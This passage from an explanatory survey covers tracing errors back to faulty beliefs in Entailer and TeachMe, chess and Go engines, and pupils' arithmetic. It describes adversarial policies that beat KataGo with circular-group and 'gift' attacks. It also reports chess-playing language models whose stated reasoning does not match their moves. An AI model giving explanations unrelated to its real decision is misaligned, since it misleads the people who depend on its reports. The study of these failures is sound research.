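BeliefBank stored beliefs without showing which of them led to an answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, added this link. Their system turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and generates premises that might support it. It then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. If the model is unsure of a premise, the system can try to prove that too. The score of a one-step proof is a product:

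score = confidence in premise 1 × confidence in premise 2 × confidence that the conclusion follows

With confidences of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, for example, the score is about 0.77. Entailer gives the answer with the highest-scoring proof. Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful because this rule decides the answer. They also call them "truthful" because the model accepts the premises, though the premises may still be false.

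Answering from proofs had little effect on accuracy. On OBQA, a set of school science questions, Entailer got 75.2 per cent right, the same as when the model answered directly. On QuaRTz, which asks about relationships between quantities, it got 75.4 per cent right, compared with 74.1 per cent for direct answers.

Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 of Entailer's wrong answers on OBQA and traced 33 per cent to false beliefs. In one, Entailer concluded that desert plants grow closer together because it believed that a shortage of water forces them to. Another 47 per cent came from bad reasoning, and the rest from faulty questions. Some of the bad reasoning used acceptable premises, so correcting a premise would be the wrong repair. For example, seeds are often found inside fruits, and a strawberry is a kind of fruit, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside.

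A third may be too low an estimate of how often false beliefs are to blame. The 51 cases include only questions that the model got right when it answered directly. They exclude questions that it got wrong both ways, where false beliefs may be more common because they could mislead the model either way.

### Correcting a premise and remembering it

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) presents TeachMe, a program built on Entailer that lets a user correct the beliefs in a proof. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes because it believes a penny consists of magnetic metal. The user objects that a penny consists of copper. TeachMe accepts this but still answers yes, now because it believes a magnet can attract copper. When the user marks that premise as false, the answer changes to no.

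TeachMe stores both corrections as English sentences. For each new question, it retrieves up to five stored sentences that share words with the question, shows them to the model, and tries to build a proof starting from each one. If the user later asks about a copper pan, the sentence about magnets and copper leads to the right answer. Unlike belief editing, TeachMe doesn't change the model itself.

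Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested this with a simulated teacher that gave feedback whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong. TeachMe got about 30 per cent of these questions wrong according to their results, or 25 per cent according to their abstract. They then tested the system on new questions, and repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with eight real users from their own organisation.

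| Test questions | Model answering directly | TeachMe before teaching | TeachMe after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA, simulated teacher | 75.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| QuaRTz, simulated teacher | 74.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% |
| 26 OBQA questions, real users | not reported | 38% | 55% |

With the simulated teacher, the scores came within about 1 point of what TeachMe achieved with feedback on every training question. But the gain over the model answering directly was only 1.8 points on each set. The test questions also shared many underlying facts with the training questions, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had to split the QuaRTz questions again to ensure this.

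The simulated teacher supplied the most important fact behind the right answer and never looked for a false premise. These results therefore show that stored facts can help with related questions, but not that anyone can find the belief behind an error.

The real users did examine the proofs. Each taught TeachMe using five questions it had got wrong, which took 19 minutes on average. The 26 test questions relied on the same five facts, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues had chosen the whole set because TeachMe did badly on it. Across all users, 41 of the 208 test answers changed from wrong to right, and 7 changed from right to wrong. Of the users' actions, 61 per cent supplied a missing or new fact, and only 12 per cent marked a fact as false.

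Stored corrections also had side effects. One user taught TeachMe that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which helped with a question about how birds find places. TeachMe then retrieved the same sentence for a question about which animal breathes with gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

More often, TeachMe failed to retrieve a correction it had stored. In a sample of 50 questions that it still got wrong after simulated teaching, the relevant fact was in memory but not retrieved in 54 per cent of cases, which left the model with only its original beliefs. In a sample of 50 answers that feedback had corrected, 24 per cent were right by luck, since they came from an irrelevant fact and an incoherent proof. An investigator who counted only the improved answers would wrongly credit the correction with these too.

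### How far the design settles the cause

Entailer builds each proof after it has a possible answer, and it can build one for almost anything. An early version proved that a rabbit has six legs from the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The proofs count as causes of the answer only because Entailer chooses the answer with the best proof. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that could give the model's direct answer when the model was more confident in it. In that version, a different answer had the best proof on 16.8 per cent of OBQA questions and 14.2 per cent of QuaRTz questions. A reader who saw only the proof for the chosen answer could not have told which version produced it.

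Even when the best proof decides the answer, correcting one of its premises may not change that answer, because another proof can support the same answer. In the penny example, TeachMe replaced one false premise with another and still answered yes. Similarly, an agent that would delete the photographs because of either of two beliefs will still delete them if only one is corrected. A proof also doesn't explain why the model is confident in its premises, so the guarantee covers only the step from premises to answer.

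A missing belief is harder to find because no line of the proof contains it. UT Austin's *Interaction with Expert* describes a medical program that gave lung cancer as its leading diagnosis for a 17-year-old girl who had endocarditis, a heart infection. A physician agreed that the symptoms fitted lung cancer but said that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. Every step might have looked acceptable to someone who did not consider her age. In Davis's session, the gap was easier to find because Rule 184 listed the unknown category among its conditions.

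All these methods also need someone who knows the truth. TeachMe's users ask questions whose answers they already know, and algorithmic debugging relies on the expert's judgement of each result. Suppose step 5 of the 16-step chain is at fault, making every later result wrong, but the expert mistakenly approves the result of step 8. The search moves on to steps 9 to 16, finds a wrong result at each step it checks, and wrongly identifies step 9 as the source of the error. If an expert has a 95 per cent chance of judging each result correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four questions right is about 81 per cent. For the ten questions in a chain of 1,024 steps, it is about 60 per cent.

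### A language model in place of the expert

The language models in these experiments are now old. Tafjord and colleagues noted that a much larger model had already scored 91 per cent on OBQA after seeing a few worked examples. More capable models may hold fewer false beliefs about magnets and rabbits, and they can do some of the expert's work.

*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) revives Shapiro's method to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A language model writes its guess at the rule as a program. If the program fails on the examples, a second program records the first one's steps as a tree, and the language model looks for the faulty steps and rewrites them.

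The recorded steps can reveal a mistake that a failed answer alone would not. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a program that runs exactly as written but is based on a wrong idea. Its rule treats one place as reachable from another only if it is two steps away, when the correct rule allows a path of any length.

With two attempts allowed per puzzle, the method solved 98.33 per cent of the public evaluation set using GPT-5.5, and 56.67 per cent using the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. This gap shows that the method's performance depends heavily on the model. When Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the gains came mainly from the recorded steps, not from rerunning the program or discussing its failures.

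The same model writes the rule and judges its steps, so it could miss an error caused by its own misconception. The puzzles partly protect against this because each comes with two to five solved examples, and a program that fails to reproduce them is wrong even if the model approves every step. The folder agent had no solved examples, so a model judging its reasoning would still need to check the backup drive.

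## Game engines: finding the misjudgement behind a bad move

A chess or Go engine's reasons are easier to check than the folder agent's. The rules determine the possible moves, and a longer search or a stronger engine can usually show whether a position was as good as the first engine's score implied. The harder problem is that the stated reason may not include the mistake behind a bad move.

### The score and the expected line

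An engine chooses a move by searching through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it stops early and uses an evaluator, which is a formula or neural network that estimates which side is winning. It then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move.

The engine's reason consists of a score and an expected line of play, which chess programmers call the principal variation. Engines measure scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). Their paper, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, treats the scores of a modern engine with enough search time as correct, and counts a move as a mistake if it lowers the player's expected win rate by 10 per cent or more.

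A bad move can have several causes. The evaluator may have misjudged a position at the end of a line. The engine may have cut a strong reply from the search because it looked unpromising. Or the search may have stopped too soon, for example one move before the opponent captures a queen.

To find out which of these happened, an investigator looks up the opponent's best reply in the engine's search tree. If the reply is missing, the engine cut it. If it is there with too high a score, the investigator follows the best play to the last position the engine examined and searches further from there. If searching a few moves deeper corrects the score, the search stopped too soon. If the score stays wrong after a long search, the evaluator is the main problem. These last two causes overlap, since with a perfect evaluator the score would have reflected the loss of the queen without any more search.

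### A misjudgement outside the expected line

Suppose an engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Scores are in pawns, and higher is better for the engine.

| Engine's move | Opponent's reply | Engine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| A | A2 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| B | B1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | B2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The opponent picks the reply with the lowest score, so the engine values A at min(1.2, 2.0) = 1.2 and B at min(0.4, 0.9) = 0.4. It plays A and reports A followed by A1, with a score of +1.2. The opponent then plays A2, which leaves the engine down the equivalent of three pawns. With the correct score for A2, the engine would have valued A at min(1.2, −3.0) = −3.0 and played B.

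The position at the end of the reported line is worth +1.2. The report is also faithful, because the engine did get its score for A from that position. But the bad move came from the false score for A2, which the report omits. Someone who checked only the positions in the reported line would find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, they would have to look for better replies to A or read the full tree. With the tree, algorithmic debugging would identify A2 as the source of the mistake, because the value of A is wrong, the score for A1 is right, and the engine calculated nothing below A2.

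Many false scores in a tree don't change which move the engine plays. If A2 were really worth +0.8, correcting its score would change the expected line, but the engine would still play A. It would switch to B only if A2's true value were below +0.4.

By contrast, correcting only one of the scores for the rejected move, B, would not change the engine's choice. If B1 were really worth +3.0, correcting that score alone would raise the value of B only to +0.9, because the opponent could still choose B2. Both scores would have to rise above +1.2 before the engine chose B over A. Similarly, the agent with two sufficient reasons for deleting a folder would still delete it if only one of them were corrected.

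Even the full tree may have gaps, because many engines use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot affect the choice. Once B1 has a score of +0.4, B cannot be worth more than that, so the engine can skip B2. This is safe if the score for B1 is right, but if it is wrong, an investigator has no score for B2 to help work out what B was worth.

### A planner that kept its assumptions

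Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues (1990) built a chess program that stored the assumptions behind each of its expectations. When an expectation failed, the program searched back through them. At least one assumption had to be false if the expectation had needed all of them, and all had to be false if any one would have been enough. The program ruled out assumptions it had confirmed during play as the cause of the failure, and stopped once it had found enough to suggest a repair.

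In the main example, a black pawn forks White's rook and knight, attacking both at once. The program, playing White, can save only one of them. It moves the more valuable rook and loses the knight, although it had expected to block every threat to its pieces.

The program could save the knight only when the rescue move was on its list of plans, no other plan had higher priority, and Black had not yet taken the knight. These conditions never all held at once. Before the program detected the threat, the rescue was not on the list. On its next turn, saving the rook had priority, and after that it was too late.

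The program could try to repair any of these conditions by detecting the threat earlier, putting the knight first, or delaying the capture with a check. In this position, only detecting the threat earlier would help. The program had been looking only for threats that Black could carry out on the next move, so the faulty assumption was that this gave enough warning.

That assumption was about how the program planned, so a report about the board would probably have left it out. The explanation "I moved the rook because it is worth more than the knight" would have been true and faithful, but it would not have helped to avoid the next fork.

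Birnbaum and colleagues report that the program could also diagnose failures caused by incomplete knowledge of the rules or by looking for threats in the wrong places. They describe how the diagnosis works but give no success rates. Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues argued in *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* that a program learning about its own planning in this way might apply the lessons to other tasks.

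The strongest engines now use neural networks to evaluate positions. A network has no list of assumptions to search, so an investigator has to infer its misjudgements from how it plays.

### KataGo's circular groups

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking programs could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to its weights.

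The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could not change the result. The rule stopped KataGo from losing this way without correcting the judgement behind the bad pass. The protected version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it.

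When Wang and colleagues repeated their training against the protected version, they got an attacker with a different strategy. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts with high confidence that it will win many moves after it has irreversibly lost. An investigator watching its score would therefore have had no warning.

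The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version of KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Against the original version with ten million visits, the attacker still won 72 per cent. But the attacker loses to amateurs, so it was exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing well.

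These results suggest that the main fault was in the evaluator. If the search had stopped too soon, ten million visits should have helped more. A network that misjudges the ring in most positions it examines will often make the same mistake deeper in the search tree.

In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, described how he had narrowed down the fault. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed ring but the inner group was still surrounded. Across many positions, the misjudgement disappeared. It did not seem to matter whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the inner group. This is strong evidence that the closed ring triggers the error.

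Wu also proposed a reason why rings cause trouble. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network may count liberties by passing running totals along a group. For example, if a stone has one liberty and the total from its eastern neighbour is three, the total passed west is four. This can work for a group with separate ends, but in a ring the totals may keep circulating and include the same liberties more than once, which would make a ring that is about to die look safe.

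According to Wu, large rings that affect the result probably occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games, so training did little to push the network towards a better method. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main causes. The edits do not test this explanation directly, because they show which positions cause the error but not how the network counts.

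Later evidence counts against part of this explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant points directly. Circular attacks beat it too. The researchers suggest that the cause may be self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and may rarely explore such positions.

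### Training on the misjudged positions

In December 2022, as a targeted correction, KataGo's training began to include games that started from hand-written positions with circular groups. These made up 0.08 per cent of training games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. Wu reported that within about two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically for many of these positions. Later versions could beat the original attacker.

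Tseng and colleagues tested whether the correction worked against new attackers. They also trained their own protected version over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained partly against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the improved defender.

| Protected version | New attack | Attacker's wins | Visits per move for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Circular | 65% | 4,096 |
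| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Circular, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Circular, from the final attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Circular, from a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops KataGo from recapturing.

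The defender from the ninth round could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But the separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defender and still found a circular attack that won 81 per cent of games. The defences helped somewhat, since this attack became less effective when the defender searched more.

The new rings differ from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle to human players, who can defend against all the versions about equally easily. The networks seem to have learned to judge particular kinds of ring, but not a rule that covers them all. Wu could say exactly what triggered the error, but training on examples of that error did not correct many similar cases.

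### Can people find the faults in an explanation?

An explanation that includes the search tree may contain the misjudgement, but people still have to find it. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues tested this in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022) with 65 people who had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases.

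The agent's search could go wrong in all the ways described above. It kept only the 20 most promising actions and the opponent's 10 most promising replies, looked two rounds ahead, and used a neural network to score the positions it reached. Another network predicted the next position, so the agent, unlike a chess engine, could be wrong about the rules. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) gives the example of an agent that believes damaged bases can sometimes be repaired, which is impossible in the game.

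At two points in the game, participants saw a diagram of the search tree that included five of the agent's 20 actions. The diagrams contained ten known errors, half in the predicted positions and half in the scores. In one error, the agent predicted two new enemy troops from a building that could produce only one. In another, it estimated the win chances of two similar purchases at 0.1 per cent and over 99 per cent.

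Everyone saw the same diagrams, but 33 participants also used a form of after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed. They had to write down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They then worked through the diagram one row at a time, answering similar questions about each problem they found. The other 32 searched in any order they liked.

| Average per participant | With after-action review | Without it |
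|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a known error | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review nearly tripled the share of errors that people found, and they found every error more often with it than without it. But people who used it still missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of the problems they reported were not among the ten. Khanna and colleagues had also made the task easier by giving everyone a tutorial, telling them that the agent would lose, and exaggerating errors that were otherwise hard to notice.

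In earlier studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found that people using the review could show that some of the agent's predictions were false. Neither finding establishes that people can pick out the decisive error. Khanna and colleagues counted any of the ten errors, whether or not it had affected the agent's choice. In the tree with moves A and B, the same scoring would give someone credit for finding any false score, even one that didn't affect which move was chosen.

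### When language models explain chess moves

Language models can explain a chess move in words and give a likely line of play. Bhaskar and colleagues tested several models on 1,000 positions from human games, using the chess engine Stockfish to check every move in those lines. One was their own model, QUEEN, which combines a small language model with a network trained to play chess.

| Model | First move not a mistake | No mistakes in the line | Good first move, mistake later |
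|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 97.1% | 66.6% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 63.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 61.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 47.1% | 26.5% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. About nine in ten of QUEEN's faulty lines began with a good move, as did about half of Luna's. So a mistake in the stated line is weak evidence that the move was bad, especially when the player is strong.

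The table also cannot show whether the models chose their moves because of these lines. QUEEN might copy the choice of its chess network and then add an explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and QUEEN disagreed with the network on 53.8 per cent of them. This makes copying less likely, but QUEEN could still choose its move in some other way that does not depend on the explanation.

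In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it is supposed to justify. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed the names of the moves from the explanations and had other models guess which move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen. On 50 puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B guessed correctly 4.7 per cent of the time from the board alone, 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation, and 68.0 per cent with the original, so most of the useful information was the name of the move.

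The low scores may partly reflect the weakness at chess of the guesser, Llama, which often failed to give a usable answer. But irrelevant explanations could also influence a model's choice. When Parfenova gave another model a brief explanation from a different puzzle, the share of correct moves among its top three choices fell from 42 to 26 per cent.

How a model learns chess can affect whether its reasoning agrees with its moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained one version of a small language model mainly to name the best move and another mainly to predict lines of play. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve both versions at chess tasks that involved written reasoning.

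The version trained on single moves ended up choosing slightly better moves, but its reasoning often had little to do with them. In one example, it discussed moving the king and rooks, then moved a pawn. Another language model rated the reasoning for effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the answer. During reinforcement learning, the average rating fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10 for the single-move version and rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the version trained on lines. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call reasoning faithful when it agrees with the final answer, which is a weaker requirement than reporting what produced the answer. Reasoning that doesn't meet even this requirement is a poor guide to the belief behind a bad move.

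False statements can also be little more than stock phrases. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) found that in 28 of 100 test positions, a chess model claimed a checkmate that did not exist. It explained these claims in nearly the same words on unrelated boards, which suggests that it was repeating a template rather than misreading each position. The false claims disappeared after reinforcement learning that penalised both them and illegal moves. The model also played legal moves more often, but it chose the best move no more often than before.

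## Tutoring studies: diagnosing and correcting students' misconceptions

A pupil with a faulty rule for subtraction tends to make the same kind of mistake on many problems, so a teacher can test a diagnosis by predicting the pupil's next wrong answer. Arithmetic is also useful to study, according to VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (1983), because written calculations mean so little to most pupils that a researcher can model how pupils do them without modelling much else they know.

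### Matching wrong answers to faulty rules

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) set out to explain why a pupil makes a mistake instead of just identifying it. They broke subtraction into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and replaced one with a faulty version, or bug. Their program BUGGY could then answer any subtraction problem as a pupil with that bug would. Trainee teachers used it as a game, setting problems and trying to work out the bug from the answers.

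Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, took over the teachers' task of diagnosing pupils' errors. It compared a pupil's answers on a test with the answers that each known bug would produce, and tried combinations of bugs when no single bug fitted.

A bug has to account for the exact digits of a wrong answer, not just the error. VanLehn gives the example of a pupil who needs to borrow when the next digit is a zero. She takes one from the digit to the left of the zero but forgets to change the zero to a nine. She will therefore answer 305 − 117 with 98 instead of 188, but she will get 315 − 117 right. A teacher who knew only that she has trouble borrowing across zeros could predict that she would get the first problem wrong, but not that she would write 98.

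In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attributed a bug to a pupil only if it reproduced all the pupil's answers on a test, which makes a chance match very unlikely. They thought bugs reflected mistaken beliefs about the skill, and distinguished them from slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5 once.

Some pupils have several bugs at once. The pupil in VanLehn's example also gave 24 as the answer to 34 − 14, because when the two digits in a column were equal she wrote that digit instead of zero. Researchers using DEBUGGY found 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of pupils. That makes 2,850 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations.

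Even with this many bugs to choose from, programs that use only pupils' answers fail to reach a diagnosis about 50 per cent of the time, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns*. The paper also compares diagnosis from error patterns with a broader assessment of what each child knew. It finds no relation between the two and concludes that the broader assessment is more suitable.

### Two rules behind one wrong answer

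Suppose a pupil writes 50 − 38 = 28. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 8 − 0 in the units. Or she may believe that zero minus any digit is that digit. The teacher can find out which by next setting a problem where the two methods give different answers.

| Problem | Correct answer | Always takes the smaller digit from the larger | Treats zero minus a digit as that digit |
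|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 36 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 50 − 38 | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 | 14 |

On 52 − 38, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 26, while a pupil whose only false belief is about zero will borrow correctly and write 14. The teacher couldn't tell these pupils apart with 58 − 36, because both would get it right.

*Diagnostic Assessment in Third-Grade Subtraction* (Vermeulen, Béguin and colleagues, 2020), a study of 694 Dutch pupils, describes taking the smaller digit from the larger as a typical error on problems such as 83 − 57. The learning platform Eedi writes multiple-choice questions around such errors and labels each wrong option with the misconception that may lead a pupil to choose it (Eedi, *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?*). If 28 were an option for 50 − 38, it would need two labels,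 because two different misconceptions could lead to that answer.

The pupil's own explanation could save the teacher some guesswork. If she explains the units column with "eight take away nothing is eight", she has probably reversed the digits. If she says "there's nothing to take it from, so it stays eight", the false belief is more likely to be about zero. She might also have copied the 8 by accident, in which case she may correct herself as soon as the teacher asks. The teacher can then check her explanation against the next problem. If she claims that she always takes the small number from the big one but answers 14 to 52 − 38, she has described her rule wrongly or too broadly.

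An explanation can also provide information that more subtraction problems would not. One pupil may reverse the digits because she thinks order doesn't matter in subtraction, as it doesn't in addition. Another may do so because a teacher once told her that you can't take a bigger number from a smaller one. Both will give the same answers on every test, but they need different corrections. VanLehn similarly warns that a bug only describes a systematic error and does not explain it.

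### How long a faulty rule lasts

A stated rule is worth correcting only if the pupil would otherwise use it again. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, reports that pupils with the same bug throughout a test often still had it two days later, and that some still had it after six months. In one study, the share of pupils with a stable bug fell steeply with age:

| American school grade | Stable bug | No bugs | Neither |
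|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 49% | 19% | 32% |
| Fourth | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Fifth | 13% | 60% | 27% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two. VanLehn attributes the fall to more older children knowing the correct method. But even among pupils who were not free of bugs, the share with stable bugs fell from about 60 per cent in third grade (49 out of 81) to 33 per cent in fifth grade (13 out of 40). A teacher who assumes that a fifth-grader's errors come from one fixed rule will therefore usually be wrong.

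Some of the other pupils switch between bugs, even during a single test. Brown and VanLehn's theory attributes this to what happens when pupils get stuck. Textbooks at the time introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the column to the left of the units is also the leftmost column. A pupil may therefore learn to borrow from a column that is both next to the units and leftmost. 365 − 109 has no such column, because the tens column is next to the units but the hundreds column is leftmost.

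The pupil then improvises. If she borrows from the leftmost column, she gets 166. If she adds ten to the units without borrowing from anywhere, she gets 266. If she borrows from the next column, she gets 256, which is correct. VanLehn reproduces a test on which one pupil did all three. Brown and VanLehn had predicted this kind of switching before anyone observed it, which is good evidence for their account.

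A teacher who asked this pupil for her reasons after each problem could have heard three different rules, all given honestly. Correcting the first rule would not have helped much, because she still would not have known where to borrow from. The folder agent's message might be misleading in the same way. If the agent did not know how to check whether a backup existed, it might assume there was one today and give some other reason for a deletion tomorrow.

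VanLehn also suggests how an improvised step could become a stable bug. Pupils learn procedures by generalising from examples, and a pupil who has just worked through a problem her own way has created a new example to generalise from, even though her answer is wrong. He presents this as speculation he had not yet tested.

### Asking for an answer and then a reason

Interviewing every pupil takes a long time. In 1988 the science education researcher David Treagust described a written alternative, now known as a two-tier test. Pupils choose an answer, then choose a reason for it from a list. The wrong reasons on the list come from misconceptions that researchers have found in interviews and written answers.

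One question in this research is which gas green plants take in when there is no light. The correct answer is oxygen, because plants respire all the time. But a pupil may choose oxygen because she thinks plants respire only in the dark. She would get full marks on an ordinary test, but the second part of this question, where she chooses one of four reasons, reveals her false belief. The format also makes lucky guesses rarer, since a pupil who guesses has a one in two chance of choosing the right gas but only a one in eight chance of choosing both the right gas and the right reason.

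The test can detect only the reasons on its list. A pupil whose real reason is missing has to choose another, and a pupil who had no particular reason may pick the one that sounds best. Pupils also choose a reason after they answer, so their choice doesn't prove that the belief produced the answer. Asking the question in different forms would help, since a pupil who really thinks that plants respire only in the dark should also get questions about plants in daylight wrong.

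### Finding misconceptions in written explanations

When pupils explain an answer in their own words, someone has to work out which misconception, if any, the explanation contains. A 2025 contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, tested whether programs could do this. *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes the data, which consisted of 52,463 explanations of answers to 15 middle-school questions from Eedi. Pupils wrote 38,095 of these, and a language model produced the rest by paraphrasing the pupils' explanations.

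Trained raters, most of them students who had taught or tutored mathematics, labelled each explanation as correct, as showing one of a few known errors for that question, or as neither. They found evidence of a possible misconception in 27 per cent of explanations and judged 41 per cent correct. For example, when pupils had to multiply 2/3 by 5, 23 per cent of explanations showed that the pupil had turned 5 into 5/5. This gives 10/15, which equals 2/3.

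Two raters independently labelled about a quarter of the explanations. Their agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues dropped one question because the raters disagreed too often.

More than 1,850 teams entered the competition. According to The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025), each program could make three guesses per explanation. It scored 1 if the first guess matched the raters' label, 1/2 if the second did and 1/3 if the third did. The best programs averaged more than 0.948. A program could earn at most 1/2 on an explanation if its first guess was wrong, so the best programs' first guesses must have matched the raters' label on at least 89.6 per cent of explanations.

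The result is impressive, but the teams' task was easier than diagnosing a new pupil on a new question. The programs trained on explanations for the same 15 questions used in the final test, so they could learn the wording typical of each error and ignore any label that had never occurred for a question. The Learning Agency recommends testing them on new questions. The scores also measure agreement with raters who had only read the explanations, so they do not show whether a pupil who appeared to turn 5 into 5/5 would do the same with another whole number.

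### People's reports of their own causes

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what caused their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

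Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by considering what would plausibly cause it. A shopper, for example, says she chose stockings for their knit because that is a sensible reason to choose stockings. They found that outside observers, given only a description of the situation, often gave the same explanations as the participants. This suggests that the participants' explanations didn't depend on special knowledge of what went on in their own minds.

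This is a serious warning for anyone who relies on stated reasons, but it applies less to some reports than to others. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are thinking, such as what they are paying attention to and what they intend. But they thought people lack direct access to the process that links these thoughts to a choice. A pupil who deliberately works out "eight take away nothing" can probably report that step, but she is much less able to say why she came to think that the order of the digits didn't matter.

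In the stockings study, the researchers discovered the effect of position by comparing choices across positions, without relying on anything the shoppers said. This is a better check than asking for reasons. The problem 52 − 38 similarly tests the pupil's rule through the pupil's answer.

### Inferring a misconception from actions

Some methods infer misconceptions from students' actions rather than their explanations. Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths (2015) applied one such method, inverse planning, to learners in games and other interactive environments. A learner chooses actions based on what she thinks they will do, so a strange detour may reveal a false belief about how the game works.

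In a game with a set task, an observer usually knows the player's goal, as with the tennis servers. In two laboratory experiments in a simple environment, the model was about as accurate as human observers at inferring people's beliefs. Rafferty and colleagues also used it to give learners feedback while they played, and to analyse data from an existing educational game. The method depends on the player trying to complete the task, so a player who is bored or exploring could appear to hold false beliefs.

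A more recent system, SENSEI, also tries to correct the misconception. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in a microwave. If an assistant just tells the cook to use a pot, it prevents this explosion, but explaining how pressure builds up inside a sealed shell may also prevent one with a whole potato.

SENSEI starts with an expert's knowledge of a task, divided into blocks such as what each object is and what each action requires and causes. It diagnoses a student in two steps:

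1. It compares the student's sequence of actions with the expert's and predicts, for each block, whether the student's version differs.
2. For each block that it has marked as different, it predicts what the student believes instead. It leaves the other blocks alone, so that the correction stays small.

Hiranaka and colleagues trained the system on simulated students with one misconception each, then tested it on students who could have several. A simulated student might, for example, confuse sugar with salt or overlook an action's harmful effects.

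| Simulated task | Share of misconceptions found | Share of its diagnoses that were real misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Making breakfast | 78.6% | 68.3% |
| Cooking in a video game | 82.8% | 64.6% |
| Operating a planetary rover | 72.6% | 45.7% |

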